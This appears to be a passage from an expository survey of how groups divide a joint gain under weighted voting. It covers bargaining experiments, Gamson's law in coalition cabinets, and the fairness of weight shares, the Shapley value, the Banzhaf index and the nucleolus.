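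But this only explains why the small party no longer has a special reason to get 50. The two partners still need each other equally, and the standard solution for two bargainers, which maximises the product of their payoffs, would give each party 50. A proportional split also needs a reason to favour the larger party, and equal pay per person is one. The coalition has three members, and only a 67 to 33 split pays them all the same. The larger party can also hold out for that split without fearing that its partner will leave. Negotiations with a binding coalition took about 42 seconds longer on average.

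Equality alone was not enough, since every vote had a person behind it under all three rules. The experiment does not show whether early commitment alone would be enough without people behind the votes.

Small parties have reason to commit early. With parties of 3, 2, 1 and 1, a party of one that waits gets about 33 if it ends up in the winning coalition, but the chance of this is only about one half, so it can expect about 17. If it commits early, it is sure of a proportional share of 25. With parties of 2, 2 and 1, the small party expects 33 either way, but early commitment removes the risk of getting nothing. In the experiment, small parties that committed early earned 7.6 points more on average than they could expect from waiting. When early commitment was possible, groups committed in a third of the first games and in all of the last four.

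Parties formed binding coalitions much less often when that option became available at the same time as agreements on shares. They did so in only 24 per cent of negotiations, because a party about to be left out could break up the deal with a concrete offer to one of the partners.

When partners form a coalition before dividing the gain, what each one gets also depends on how they then divide it. In Kamm and Siegenthaler's experiment, every member of a minimal winning coalition had to accept the division, so the small partner kept a veto. Ke and colleagues also had players form coalitions before dividing the gain, but there extra votes could make it harder for a strong player to find partners, because that player might be too powerful when the winners divided the gain.

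### Do players learn who has power?

Subjects who earn what theory predicts may have understood the voting rule, or they may only have learned which offers succeed in a particular game. Esposito and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by having groups of four divide 100 points. Before each round of bargaining, two of the four each chose between two options, and their choices together determined how many votes everyone had. They saw the resulting votes but not the power that went with them, and more votes did not always mean more power. The subjects faced one set of vote distributions for 16 rounds, a second set for two rounds and a third for the last two.

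Many subjects learned to choose the option that gave them more power in the set they knew. But even those who had chosen well often failed to do so in a new set, especially if they had rarely seen a veto player. Average earnings in the bargaining stage approached the Shapley-Shubik index when there was no veto player and the core when there was one. This 2010 working paper is marked as very preliminary, so the result needs confirmation.

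If this holds, people learn from practice what a position is worth without learning how votes produce power. That would fit the results of Maaser and colleagues, whose subjects needed repeated play to stop treating extra votes as extra power, and a break helped. People who set the voting rules of a real council may not get that practice, because they do so only once or a few times.

### Bargaining by chat

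In real negotiations people also talk, and this seems to bring the divisions closer to equality. In *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining* (Lu and Stancsics, 2024), 144 students in Zurich bargained in groups of three through an unrestricted public chat, with five minutes to divide up to 100 points. In three versions of the game, nobody could win anything without one "big" player. The big player and one small player could win 10, 30 or 90 points, depending on the version, and all three players could win 100. Subjects who did well in an earlier task were more likely to be the big player, so the role was partly earned.

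If a pair could win the full 100, this game would be Example B. When a pair is worth Y, the big player's Shapley value is (100 + Y)/3. The nucleolus gives the big player a third of the 100 if Y is at most 33⅓, and Y otherwise.

| Worth of the big player with one small player | Big player's Shapley value | Big player's nucleolus share | Big player's average earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 36.7 | 33.3 | about 34 |
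| 30 | 43.3 | 33.3 | about 35 |
| 90 | 63.3 | 90.0 | about 41 |

The big player's earnings rose with its bargaining power, but much less than either solution predicts. The most common result in every version was an equal or nearly equal split among all three. The big player got more than 50 points only by leaving a small player out, usually after the two small players competed to offer it more.

Lu and Stancsics conclude that the nucleolus describes the pattern better than the Shapley value, because earnings barely changed between the first two versions. This is weak evidence, since the Shapley value predicts a rise of only 6.7 points there, which the many equal splits could hide. In the third version the Shapley value is closer, off by about 23 points compared with about 49 for the nucleolus.

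Lu and Stancsics report that in 1977 Keith Murnighan and Alvin Roth studied a game like Example B, in which one big player needed either of two interchangeable partners. The results were much closer to the Shapley value. The big player earned less when the subjects could communicate more, which may partly explain the difference. The incentives also differed, since the group lost nothing by leaving someone out in the 1977 game but lost at least 10 points in the Zurich game.

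A fourth version tested the null player condition. Two players could win 100 together, and the third added nothing to any coalition. The Shapley value, the nucleolus and the core all give the third player nothing. In the experiment, that player received about 20 points on average and got nothing in only 12 of 60 games. Hopes of a later favour are unlikely to explain this, since subjects were just as generous in the last round. When Lu and Stancsics asked their subjects about the null player condition afterwards, many disagreed with it.

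## Do coalition governments divide ministries by seats or by power?

When no party has a majority in parliament, the parties that govern together have to divide a fixed number of ministries. Political scientists have recorded this division for more than a thousand cabinets, the largest body of evidence on how people divide a joint gain outside the laboratory. In Western Europe since 1945, seats explain the division better than power does. A party's share of the ministries is close to its share of the governing parties' seats, although small parties get somewhat more and large ones somewhat less.

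### From Gamson's claim to a test

William Gamson, an American sociologist, argued in 1961 that each partner in a coalition gets a share of its gain in proportion to what the partner contributes. In 1973 Eric Browne and Mark Franklin tested this on postwar cabinets in 12 Western European countries and Israel. They found that each governing party's share of the ministries was roughly proportional to its share of the coalition's seats.

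Later researchers usually fitted a straight line to such data. Paul Warwick and James Druckman's line, from 2006, is typical:

share of ministries = 0.07 + 0.79 × share of the coalition's seats.

If Gamson's law held exactly, the constant would be 0 and the slope 1. On the estimated line, a party with 10 per cent of the coalition's seats gets about 15 per cent of the ministries, and a party with 60 per cent gets about 54. Parties with less than about a third of the seats get more than their proportional share, and larger parties get less.

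Ministries are divided within a coalition that has already formed, whereas a power index covers every party before any coalition exists. *The Logic of Gamson's Law* (Carroll and Cox, 2007) gives the example of a parliament in which A, B and C hold 44, 34 and 22 per cent of the seats. As in the council of 48, 37 and 15, any two have a majority, so each has an index of a third. If A and C form a government, they share the whole cabinet and B gets no ministries. Dividing by seats gives A two thirds of the cabinet, and dividing by power gives A half. Half is consistent with an index of a third, because each party belongs to two of the three possible pairs, and getting half in those two and nothing in the other averages a third.

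### Seats against bargaining weight

Parties with more seats usually have more power, so ministries could closely match seats even if power were the real cause. Warwick and Druckman therefore put both into the same regression, measuring power by a party's minimal weight (its weight when the game is represented with the smallest possible whole numbers). Carroll and Cox report that seats were still the main influence on a party's share of the ministries.

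Ansolabehere and colleagues measured parties by their minimal weights instead of their seats, as bargaining models do, in the parliaments of 14 countries between 1946 and 2001. Seats were a poor substitute for these weights, and some parties with up to a tenth of the seats had no weight. For every 10 percentage points of the parliament's total weight, a governing party got about 11 points of the ministries. The party that formed the government got another 15 points, or about two ministries in an average cabinet of 15.

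These results lie between two theories. If partners divided the ministries in proportion to minimal weight, each 10 points of weight would add about 20 points to a party's share of the ministries, and the party forming the government would get no bonus. The Baron-Ferejohn model predicts that each 10 points of weight would add 10 points, and that the party forming the government would get a bonus of about 45. The observed gain from weight was close to the Baron-Ferejohn prediction, but the bonus was only a third as large as predicted.

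Ansolabehere and colleagues also looked separately at the 36 parliaments in which three parties had equal minimal weights. On average, the party that formed the government got 63 per cent of the ministries. This is far from an even split and close to the two thirds that the Baron-Ferejohn model predicts, but it is also about what division by seats would give. The largest party, which formed the government in 26 of the 36 cases, had 44 per cent of the seats on average, the second 39 per cent and the third 12 per cent. The largest party would therefore contribute 53 per cent of the coalition's seats if it governed with the second party and 79 per cent with the third. So the 63 per cent is evidence against an even split between equally powerful partners, but not against Gamson's law as Browne and Franklin tested it.

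### Why the choice of variables matters

The two research teams studied many of the same cabinets but disagree, largely because they measured party size differently. Ansolabehere and colleagues show this by running several versions of the regression on the same 682 cases. The table gives the bonus for the party that formed the government, in percentage points of the cabinet.

| Measure of a party's size | Bonus if every ministry counts as one | Bonus if the prime minister counts as three |
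| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the coalition's seats | 1 | 13 |
| Share of all seats in parliament | 7 | 19 |
| Share of all minimal weight in parliament | 15 | 25 |

Measuring a party's seats as a share of the whole parliament instead of the coalition raises the bonus from 1 to 7 points. A party with 20 per cent of all seats can expect many more ministries with one coalition partner than with four, and only its share of the coalition's seats reflects this.

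Replacing seats with minimal weights raises the estimated bonus for forming the government from 7 points to 15. Minimal weights hide differences in size. In Carroll and Cox's example, parties with 44 and 22 per cent of the seats both have a weight of 1. If the larger party tends to get more ministries, the estimated bonus includes this effect of size, because the larger party usually forms the government. This cannot easily account for the whole bonus, because Ansolabehere and colleagues still found a bonus of 14 points after dropping every coalition in which the largest party had formed the government.

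A party's share of the coalition's seats also fits best, explaining 87 per cent of the variation in ministries, compared with 72 per cent for minimal weights. Part of that gap is again due to the denominator, since seats explain 78 per cent when both measures are shares of the whole parliament.

If only power can matter, including seats in the regression adds noise, and seats might pick up part of power's effect. But a regression without seats cannot test whether they matter. Including both measures is the fairer test, and in Western Europe seats predict ministry shares better than power does. This test can still mislead, because minimal weights are an imperfect measure of real bargaining power. They ignore, for instance, which parties refuse to work together. In laboratory experiments, Fréchette and colleagues also found that a standard regression showed an effect of votes even when partners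 had split their money almost equally.

Bargaining power may matter more for which parties enter government than for how they divide the ministries. Cutler and colleagues (2016) modelled the two questions together in *Cabinet formation and portfolio distribution in European multi-party systems*. They found that bargaining models helped to predict which parties entered government, but the division of ministries followed a norm of proportionality.

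### Shares that have to add up to 100

All the regressions so far treat each party as a separate case, although one party can get a larger share of a cabinet only if another gets a smaller one. Martin and Vanberg's *Refining Gamson* (2026) shows the problems this causes, using data on 910 parties in 308 governments from 16 parliamentary democracies. An ordinary regression on these data gives a constant of 0.068 and a slope of 0.79, nearly the same line as Warwick and Druckman's.

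That line gives each party 6.8 per cent of the ministries plus 79 per cent of its seat share. Since the seat shares add up to 100 per cent, the predictions for a two-party government add up to 2 × 6.8 + 79, or about 93 per cent of the cabinet, and those for a five-party government add up to 113 per cent. The predicted shares total less than 95 per cent in 46 per cent of the governments and more than 105 per cent in another 31 per cent. Earlier researchers often dropped one party from each government at random. This avoids counting the same information twice, because the last party's share follows from the others, but the predictions still do not add up to 100 per cent.

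Martin and Vanberg compare ratios instead. For a government of two parties, they relate the ratio of the partners' ministries to the ratio of their seats, with both on a logarithmic scale. Any predicted ratio converts back into two shares that add up to 100. In larger governments, they compare the smallest party with the geometric mean of all the larger ones (the nth root of the product of n numbers). They then set that party aside and repeat the step with the next smallest, ending with a comparison of the two largest. A government of five parties gives four comparisons, and the whole data set gives 602.

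The slope on this scale is 0.71. For two parties this means

ratio of ministries = (ratio of seats)^0.71.

An exponent of 1 would mean exactly proportional shares, and an exponent of 0 would mean equal shares. A party with a third as many seats as its partner gets 0.46 times as many ministries. In a cabinet of 16, it gets 5 ministries, where strict proportionality would give it 4. In Martin and Vanberg's summary, 4 per cent more seats bring a party only about 3 per cent more ministries.

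They conclude that the link between seats and ministries is weaker than the usual slope of 0.79 implies. But their slope of 0.71 is an exponent, so the two numbers are on different scales and the difference between them is smaller than it looks. For two parties, an exponent of 0.71 gives a curve that is steep for very small and very large parties and flatter in the middle. A straight line fitted to this curve between seat shares of 10 and 90 per cent has a slope of about 0.78, so the new formula describes nearly the same average pattern as the old one. The new formula does fit better, as the ordinary regression's total squared error is 56 per cent larger.

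The more important finding is that the slope clearly varies from one government to another in the comparison of ratios, though the ordinary regression had shown no sign of this. The standard deviation of the slope is about 0.13, so roughly two thirds of governments have slopes between 0.58 and 0.84. The slope also varies among governments of the same country, which suggests to Martin and Vanberg that the circumstances of each negotiation matter more than a country's lasting institutions.

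### Does the prime minister's party get more?

Bargaining theory predicts a bonus for the party that proposes the government, which usually becomes the prime minister's party. Most studies of Western Europe have not found this bonus, and they have repeatedly used the same 14 countries. In *Is there a Prime Ministerial Party Advantage in Portfolio Allocation?*, Bormann, Golder and Jang collected data on other cabinets that a parliament could vote out. The table gives the bonus in percentage points of the cabinet, first for parties with equal shares of the coalition's seats and then for parties with equal Banzhaf power.

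| Cabinets | Number | Bonus, given seats | Bonus, given Banzhaf power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 Western European countries since the Second World War | 344 | −2 | 10 |
| 57 other democracies since the Second World War | 476 | 6 | 18 |
| 22 European democracies, 1919 to 1939 | 285 | 13 | 22 |
| 26 Indian states, 1977 to 2019 | 111 | 9 | 20 |

In the usual 14 countries, the prime minister's party gets slightly fewer ministries than would be proportional to its seats. This shortfall is no longer statistically significant when Bormann and colleagues compare only parties in the same country or the same cabinet. Everywhere else, the prime minister's party gets more than its proportional share. In a cabinet of 15 ministries, the bonus is about one ministry in the other postwar democracies and two in Europe between the wars. The Indian result is the least secure because it is not statistically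 significant in some of their checks.

The last column shows again how much the result depends on the measure of size. In the same 14 countries, replacing seats with Banzhaf power turns a loss of 2 points into a gain of 10.

The pattern varies by period as well as by region. Between the wars, the prime minister's party had a 15-point bonus in the countries that now show none, and each 10 points of the coalition's seats brought a party only about 5 points of the ministries instead of 8. Gamson's law therefore describes postwar Western Europe well, but it fits the same region less well a generation earlier. Bormann and colleagues leave the reason open, and they warn that researchers have repeatedly revised their theories to fit one set of cabinets and then tested the new theories on the same set.

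All these figures count every ministry equally. The post of prime minister is worth more than an ordinary ministry, so the party that holds it does better than a count of posts suggests, in Western Europe too.

### Pacts before the election

Carroll and Cox attribute proportionality to agreements that parties make before an election. When a party in a pact campaigns, it wins seats for itself, but it also raises the chance that the pact will have a majority, which benefits its allies. If the allies have agreed to divide the ministries by bargaining power, extra seats often bring a party no extra ministries, so each ally has a reason to leave the campaigning to the others. Agreeing to divide the ministries by seats gives each party a reason to campaign harder.

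In one example, two small, equal parties form an alliance against a large one. If the allies divide the ministries by bargaining power, they have a 50 per cent chance of a majority. If they divide them entirely by seats, each ally puts more than twice as much effort into the campaign, and the chance rises to 72 per cent. Campaigning is costly, so the allies do best when they divide about 90 per cent of the ministries by seats and 10 per cent by power.

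The model assumes that parties keep such promises after the election, when one of them may have a better offer. Carroll and Cox argue that parties trade votes so often that they would lose more than they gained by breaking a promise. Some parties have kept their promises, including the Portuguese parties that campaigned together in 1979 and 1980. After winning, they announced that they would divide the ministries in proportion to seats, and they did.

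Carroll and Cox tested the idea on majority governments only. They divided these into governments whose members had publicly announced a pact and those whose members had not, and included both seats and minimal weight in the regression.

| Governments | Coefficient on seats | Coefficient on minimal weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 democracies, 1997 to 2005: announced pact | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 27 democracies, 1997 to 2005: all others | 0.49 | 0.38 |
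| Western Europe, 1945 to 2000: announced pact | 1.17 | −0.16 |
| Western Europe, 1945 to 2000: all others | 0.64 | 0.25 |

When parties had announced a pact, they divided ministries almost exactly in proportion to seats, and power had no significant positive effect. Without a pact, both seats and power mattered. France, Germany and Italy each had governments of both kinds, and in all three the governments with pacts followed seats more closely, which makes it less likely that the electoral system or some other national feature explains the result. The result also fits the laboratory finding that shares move towards proportionality when partners can commit to each other before they divide the gain.

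But pacts cannot easily explain Gamson's law as a whole. In Western Europe only 40 of the 683 governing parties (6 per cent) belonged to an announced pact, and seats also had a large effect among the rest. Carroll and Cox think some of the other governments probably rested on unannounced pacts, which is possible but hard to check.

### Factions inside parties

The models in which seats do not matter treat each party as a single player. *Nonunitary Parties, Government Formation, and Gamson's Law* (Cox 2021) drops this assumption. In Cox's model, negotiations must include everyone who can deprive the coalition of its majority, even a faction of a party, and nobody has a built-in advantage such as the right to make the first proposal.

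Dividing the gain by power can give the same result as dividing it by seats if the players are individual members rather than parties. In an extreme case, two parties with 34 and 17 members form a government in a parliament of 100, where a majority is 51. If each party is a single player, the two need each other equally. But any one of the 51 members could also bring the government down by leaving. If all 51 have equal power and share the gain equally, the larger party's members receive two thirds of it, which is also their share of the coalition's seats.

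In the model as Bormann and colleagues describe it, a party's predicted share of the ministries is a weighted average of its seat share and an equal share, which is one divided by the number of parties in the government. In the 14 Western European countries they estimate weights of 0.76 on the seat share and 0.25 on the equal share. In a two-party coalition, a party with a quarter of the coalition's seats would then get 0.76 × 25 + 0.25 × 50, or about 31 per cent of the ministries. Martin and Vanberg's formula gives the same figure.

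The model therefore fits Western Europe well, but it predicts no bonus for the prime minister's party. When Bormann and colleagues added one to the equation, it was close to zero in the 14 countries and between 7 and 13 points in the other three samples. Between the wars, the weights on seats and on the equal share were also nearly the same, at 0.46 and 0.42.

Ansolabehere and colleagues suggest a simpler reason for the small parties' bonus, which is that a ministry can't be split and a party that joins a government may expect at least one. In a cabinet of 15, one ministry is 6.7 per cent of the total, about the size of the constant in the usual regressions.

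### Answering to voters

Party leaders also have to defend the bargain to their voters. In an earlier paper, Martin and Vanberg used this need to reconcile the proportional division of ministries with theories in which bargaining power decides the outcome. Supporters cannot watch the negotiations, and few could work out how many majorities their party might have joined, but anyone can compare the number of ministries with the number of seats. A leader who accepts much less than a proportional share looks like a poor negotiator, even if the party's position was weak, so each side has a reason to insist on a proportional number of ministries.

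This explanation doesn't depend on a formal pact or organised factions, so it could apply to most governments. It is less good at explaining the differences between periods. Parties between the wars also had to face their voters, yet the prime minister's party took a large bonus and seats counted for less. The argument also implies that power should affect the parts of the bargain that voters find harder to count, such as which ministries a party gets or what the partners agree to do in office. Nearly all the tests of Gamson's law rely on counts of ministries, so they would miss those effects.

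## Which division is fair?

The four main rules divide a gain of 100 in the two running examples as follows.

| Rule | Example A: player A | Player B | Players C, D and E, each | Example B: player A | Player B | Player C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight shares | 35 | 20 | 15 | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| Normalised Banzhaf index | 44 | 20 | 12 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Shapley value | 45 | 20 | 11⅔ | 66⅔ | 16⅔ | 16⅔ |
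| Nucleolus | 37.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

In Example A, the game [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], no player's share differs by more than 10 between rules. In Example B, the game [51; 50, 49, 1], A's share ranges from 50 to 100 and B's from 0 to 49. The table cannot show which division is fair, because the reasons for preferring one division to another depend on what the weights stand for. The 50, 49 and 1 might be tonnes of grain, hours of work, residents, or votes that a founder handed out a century ago, and the same coalitions would win in each case.

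### When every unit of weight adds to the gain

Suppose three farmers deliver 50, 49 and 1 tonnes of grain to a buyer who pays 1 for every tonne. Together they earn 100, and any smaller group would earn 1 for every tonne it delivered. Few people would object to paying them 50, 49 and 1.

All four rules give this division. B adds 49 to the earnings of any group, so B's Shapley and Banzhaf values are both 49. The Banzhaf values already add up to 100, so normalising them changes nothing. The nucleolus gives each farmer at least what they could earn alone, and those amounts add up to 100, so it gives the same division.

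The Shapley value and the weight rule both rest on the idea that people should be paid for what they add. They divide the gain differently in Example B because the group there earns nothing until it reaches 51 units, and any further units add nothing. If each unit of money invested in a company earns the same return, there is a good reason to pay dividends in proportion to shares, even if one shareholder controls the board.

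### When weight only helps to reach a threshold

In Example B, a supplier offers a flat discount of 100 to any group of households that orders at least 51 units of heating oil. Households A, B and C want 50, 49 and 1 units and would buy them anyway. A's order needs one more unit to qualify, and C can supply it as well as B can, so B has no good reason to ask for 49 times as much as C. A rule based on power suits this case, since it treats B and C alike and gives more to A, whom both of them need.

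The supplier could instead take 1 off the price of every unit once the group reaches 51. A and B would then save 99 together, A and C would save 51, and all three would save 100. B and C together would save nothing. Across the six sequences in which the buyers can join, A adds 0, 0, 99, 100, 51 and 100, which averages 58.3. B averages 32.8 and C 8.8. B now gets much more than C because a larger order saves more. The Shapley value depends on the size of an order only when size affects the gain.

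But supplying weight can also have a cost that the game leaves out. Suppose that A, B and C spend 50, 49 and 1 hours on a competition entry that needs 51 hours of work to win a prize of 100. The Shapley value gives B and C 16⅔ each, although B worked 49 times as long. One answer is to repay the costs first and divide only what is left. If an hour of work costs each of them 0.4, the repayments total 40 and leave 60. Repaying the hours and dividing the 60 by the Shapley value gives A 20 + 40 = 60, B 19.6 + 10 = 29.6 and C 0.4 + 10 = 10.4. If an hour costs nothing, everyone gets their Shapley value, and if it costs 1, the repayments use up the prize and everyone gets a share proportional to their weight.

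This method pays B for 49 hours that the entry did not need, since A and C could have won without B. That seems fair if the three agreed to work together before they knew how much work the entry would take, but it is harder to defend if B joined uninvited.

### When the weights count people

Suppose three towns, A, B and C, with 50,000, 49,000 and 1,000 residents, win a grant of 100 to pay out to their residents. If they divide the grant by the Shapley value, B and C get the same amount, so each resident of C gets 49 times as much as each resident of B. In Example A, if populations were proportional to the weights, a resident of A would get about 65 per cent more than a resident of C, D or E. The residents have done nothing to deserve these differences, which come only from their representatives' voting rule.

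The weight rule gives every resident the same amount. Population is not the only reasonable measure, since money for repairing flood damage should probably be divided according to the damage. But power is a poor measure here, because the gain belongs to the residents and the representatives only act for them.

Penrose's square-root rule also starts from the number of people represented, but it concerns citizens' influence on decisions. Felsenthal and Machover complain that later writers treated influence as something members can add up and share out, like money. A council can give its members votes by the square-root rule and still divide its budget in proportion to population.

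### When nobody earned the weights

Some weights do not represent work, money or people. Suppose the founder of a trust gave 50, 49 and 1 votes to families A, B and C, whose descendants now have 100 to share. The weight rule has little support here, because B gave up nothing for its 48 extra votes and can do nothing for the group with them that C could not do with its single vote.

The case for dividing by power is better than the case for dividing by weight, but A's strong position is as much an accident as B's extra votes. Someone who accepts the founder's rules can argue that A's agreement is worth more because the others cannot act without it. Someone who thinks the rules are arbitrary has no reason to reward A for them, and would divide the money equally or by need. A mixture of the Shapley value and equal division is a natural compromise. Half of each would give the families 50, 25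 and 25.

### A division that splitting and merging cannot change

The weight rule also has a practical advantage, which economists have studied through bankruptcies. When a firm owes more than it has, the proportional rule pays each creditor the same fraction of their claim. Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026), in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, call it the most widely used rule in practice. They credit Barry O'Neill, who also described the rule of paying creditors in random order, with the best-known argument for it. In 1982 O'Neill proved that it is the only rule that satisfies five conditions:

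- Merging several claims, or splitting one claim among several people, never changes the total that those claims receive.
- Equal claims receive equal amounts.
- A small change in the claims causes only a small change in the payments.
- The rule pays out the whole estate.
- Adding someone with a claim of zero changes nothing.

If all creditors but one merged into a single claimant, the remaining creditor would receive the same amount as before. That creditor's payment can therefore depend only on their own claim, the total of all claims and the size of the estate. Splitting a claim in two must also leave its total payment unchanged, so a claim of 50 receives as much as claims of 30 and 20 together. The only continuous rule with this property is to pay a constant rate per unit claimed.

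Two alternative rules fail the first condition. Constrained equal awards gives everyone the same amount, up to their claim, and constrained equal losses has everyone lose the same amount, up to their claim. The table shows how each rule divides an estate of 120.

| Rule | Payments for claims of 60, 60 and 120 | First two creditors together | The same two after merging into one claim of 120 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
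| Proportional | 30, 30, 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Constrained equal awards | 40, 40, 40 | 80 | 60 |
| Constrained equal losses | 20, 20, 80 | 40 | 60 |

Creditors gain by splitting their claims under equal awards and by merging them under equal losses, as *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (2026) also shows. Splitting a weight can also raise a member's total share under either power index, depending on the quota. A group whose members can easily open new accounts or register new companies therefore has a good reason to divide by weight.

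However, the weight rule does not stop people from exaggerating their weight. Zumer and colleagues study creditors who choose how much to claim and pay legal costs in proportion to the claim. Under the proportional rule, creditors always report the truth only if it costs nothing to prove an honest claim and at least 1 to make each unit of false claim. In some bankruptcies an extra unit of claim can bring almost a whole unit of money, so a lower cost would not always deter false claims. In others it brings almost nothing, so any cost of proof would lead some honest creditors to claim less than they are owed. Exaggeration matters little for shares in a company register, which anyone can count, but it does matter for hours of work that people record themselves.

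The two standard objections to weight shares are that they give something to null players, such as Luxembourg in the early Council of Ministers, and that they change when the same game is written with different weights. Giving a null player a share is hard to defend if votes are only a way of reaching decisions, but if they stand for taxes paid or people represented, the share has a reason that does not depend on the voting rule. This also answers the second objection, since people who invested 35 and 20 have no reason to use the weights 3 and 2 instead. Where the weights stand for nothing outside the game, as in the Security Council, neither objection has a good answer.

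### Paying for contributions

The Shapley value is fair if people deserve a share of what they add. It does not reward anyone for the luck of being included when someone else could have done nearly as well. *Fair Division by Contribution* (Bei, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a funding agency that has $200,000 for five research proposals, each of which can use up to $100,000. The proposals produce 10, 3.1, 3, 2 and 1 units of social value per dollar. Fully funding the first two would produce the most value, but the third would get nothing despite being almost as good as the second.

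Bei and colleagues calculate each proposal's Shapley value, taking the worth of any group of proposals to be the value it could produce with the whole budget. The second proposal's Shapley value is 167,000 units and the third's is 157,000, out of a total of 1,310,000. The agency cannot give every proposal its full Shapley value, because each can use only so much money and cannot pass value to the others. The most it can guarantee each one is 72 per cent of that value, which takes $38,900 for the second proposal and $37,800 for the third. Bei and colleagues base each person's claim on what that person can contribute, and contrast this with studies in which the weights come from outside and express entitlements.

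The Shapley value does not reward effort that adds nothing to any coalition. A party that campaigns hard but ends up as a null player gets nothing, the same as a party that did not campaign. If the group asked for that effort, it can repay the cost before dividing the rest, as with the competition entry. If it did not, leaving the effort unrewarded seems right.

The Shapley value can also be unstable. In Example B, it gives A and B 83⅓ between them, but together they could take all 100 and leave C out. If they split it 75 to 25, both would do better. De Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, note that some people see this as a matter of fairness as well as stability, because a group that could earn 100 by itself has a kind of property right to it. On this view, only divisions in the core are fair, and in Example B the only such division gives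 everything to A.

But A owes this result to the competition between B and C, since A can win nothing alone. When the core is empty, as in Example A, no division is stable, but an impartial person who can bind everyone to the result need not worry about this.

The nucleolus is useful when members remain free to leave. In Example A it treats all the minimal winning coalitions equally, which is a reasonable idea of fairness between groups. But it can be harsh on individuals, because a group's complaint does not depend on how the group divides its money among its members. In Example B, B and C receive nothing and have no complaint, because even together they cannot win anything without A.

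### Turning the Banzhaf index into money

The normalised Banzhaf shares are close to the Shapley shares in both examples but are harder to justify as a division of money. Felsenthal and Machover warn that the sum of the absolute indices is not the group's total influence, and dividing by that sum is not the only way to make the shares add up to 100.

In Example B, the absolute indices, multiplied by 100, are 75, 25 and 25, which add up to 125 instead of 100. Reducing each amount by the same proportion gives the normalised index, with shares of 60, 20 and 20. Subtracting 8⅓ from each amount gives the Shapley value, with shares of 66⅔, 16⅔ and 16⅔. In Example A, subtracting an equal amount from each player gives 57.5 to A, 20 to B and 7.5 to each of the others, whereas A gets 44 under the normalised index.

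In *A Characterization of Egalitarian and Proportional Sharing Principles*, Funaki, Koriyama and Nakada (2026) study how to adjust a rule whose shares do not add up to the gain. They require that players with equal old shares get equal new shares, and that a player's new share depend only on that player's old share and the total of the old shares. Adding conditions on how shares respond to changes in the game leaves only the equal and the proportional adjustment. The proportional one is better for the Banzhaf index in at least one respect, because it leaves null players at zero. An equal reduction would have made Luxembourg, a null player in the early Council, pay about 5 out of every 100 divided.

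*Axiomatizations of the normalized Banzhaf value and the Shapley value* (van der Laan and van den Brink, 1998) gives a set of axioms that only the normalised Banzhaf index satisfies, although the index fails some of the axioms behind the original Banzhaf value. These axioms justify a division only if they are good reasons for dividing money that way. *Postulates and Paradoxes of Relative Voting Power* describes three paradoxes serious enough to discredit an index of relative power. The Shapley-Shubik index avoids all three, but the Banzhaf index does not. For example, a player's normalised Banzhaf index can fall when the player takes over someone else's votes.

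The normalised Banzhaf index exactly fits one arrangement. A fund pays the same bonus to every member whose vote decides a result, and members vote independently, each equally likely to vote for or against. Over many votes, each member's share of the bonuses approaches its normalised index. This is a reasonable way to reward turning up and voting, but few groups that divide a single gain intend anything like it.

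### Sharing by what each player earns alone

Another rule, the proportional division value, divides the joint gain in proportion to what each player could earn alone, rather than by weight. If three traders could earn 30, 20 and 10 alone and 90 together, the rule gives them 45, 30 and 15.

Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues (2026) show in *Characterizations of Proportional Division Value in TU-Games via Fixed-Population Consistency* that two conditions single out the proportional division value. First, if the joint gain changes while every smaller coalition earns the same as before, everyone's share must change by the same factor. Second, if the joint gain falls by the total of what the players could earn alone, each player's share must fall by what that player could earn alone.

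The traders' separate earnings add up to 60, so the second condition relates a joint gain of 90 to one of 30. When the gain falls from 90 to 30, the first trader's share x must fall to x/3 by the first condition, and to x − 30 by the second, because that trader earns 30 alone. Setting x/3 = x − 30 gives x = 45. The same calculation gives the other two traders 30 and 15.

In Examples A and B, no player can win alone, so everyone's separate earnings are zero and the rule would have to divide zero by zero. The rule is undefined for every simple game of this kind, which includes nearly every council and parliament that has to bargain. If exactly one player can win alone, that player gets everything. A related rule first gives each player what they could earn alone and then splits the rest equally. In Examples A and B, it gives everyone the same share.

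The rule ignores what pairs and other intermediate groups can earn. Funaki and colleagues acknowledge this but defend the rule as simple and useful when those earnings are hard to estimate. It may suit business partners who have separate incomes, but it does not help in a vote that no one can win alone.

### Combining the principles

The weighted Shapley value, which Shapley introduced in 1953, uses both weight and contribution. It breaks a game into the prizes known as Harsanyi dividends, as in the proof of Shapley's theorem, but divides each prize among the players needed for it in proportion to their weights instead of equally. If two partners need each other to gain 100 and have invested 99 and 1, they get 99 and 1 instead of 50 each. This is sensible if the investments are real costs.

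In other games the results can be strange. In Example B, AB and AC each have a prize of 100, and ABC has a correction of −100. With the weights 50, 49 and 1, the shares are

- A: 100 × (50/99 + 50/51 − 50/100) = 98.5
- B: 100 × (49/99 − 49/100) = 0.5
- C: 100 × (1/51 − 1/100) = 1.0.

B has 49 times C's weight but gets half as much as C, because B also bears 49 per cent of the negative correction. In Example A, using the original weights gives A 49.1, B 16.5 and the others 11.4 each. This division is further from the weight shares than the ordinary Shapley value is. The weighted Shapley value is therefore not a compromise between power and weight. It also gives different shares to players with the same role and depends on the choice of weights.

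Mixing the Shapley value with equal division is more predictable. Economists call the results egalitarian Shapley values. Feys derives them by letting a null player receive a fixed fraction of an equal share, and also lists earlier derivations. One starts from Young's condition that a player's share must not fall if none of the player's contributions falls, but applies it only when the joint gain does not fall either. Shares can then depend on the size of the gain as well as on contributions, so even a null player can benefit from a larger gain. Another requires only that a null player never receives a negative share when the group has gained something.

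In Example A, 60 per cent of the Shapley value plus 40 per cent of an equal share gives exactly the weight shares of 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15. Player A, for example, gets 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 20 = 35. This is a coincidence, as the same mixture gives 53⅓, 23⅓ and 23⅓ in Example B, which are not the weight shares. Still, a group could reach the weight shares in Example A without believing that weight matters. In the early Council, the same mixture would have given Luxembourg 6⅔ of every 100, more than its weight share of 5.9.

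### What impartial people choose

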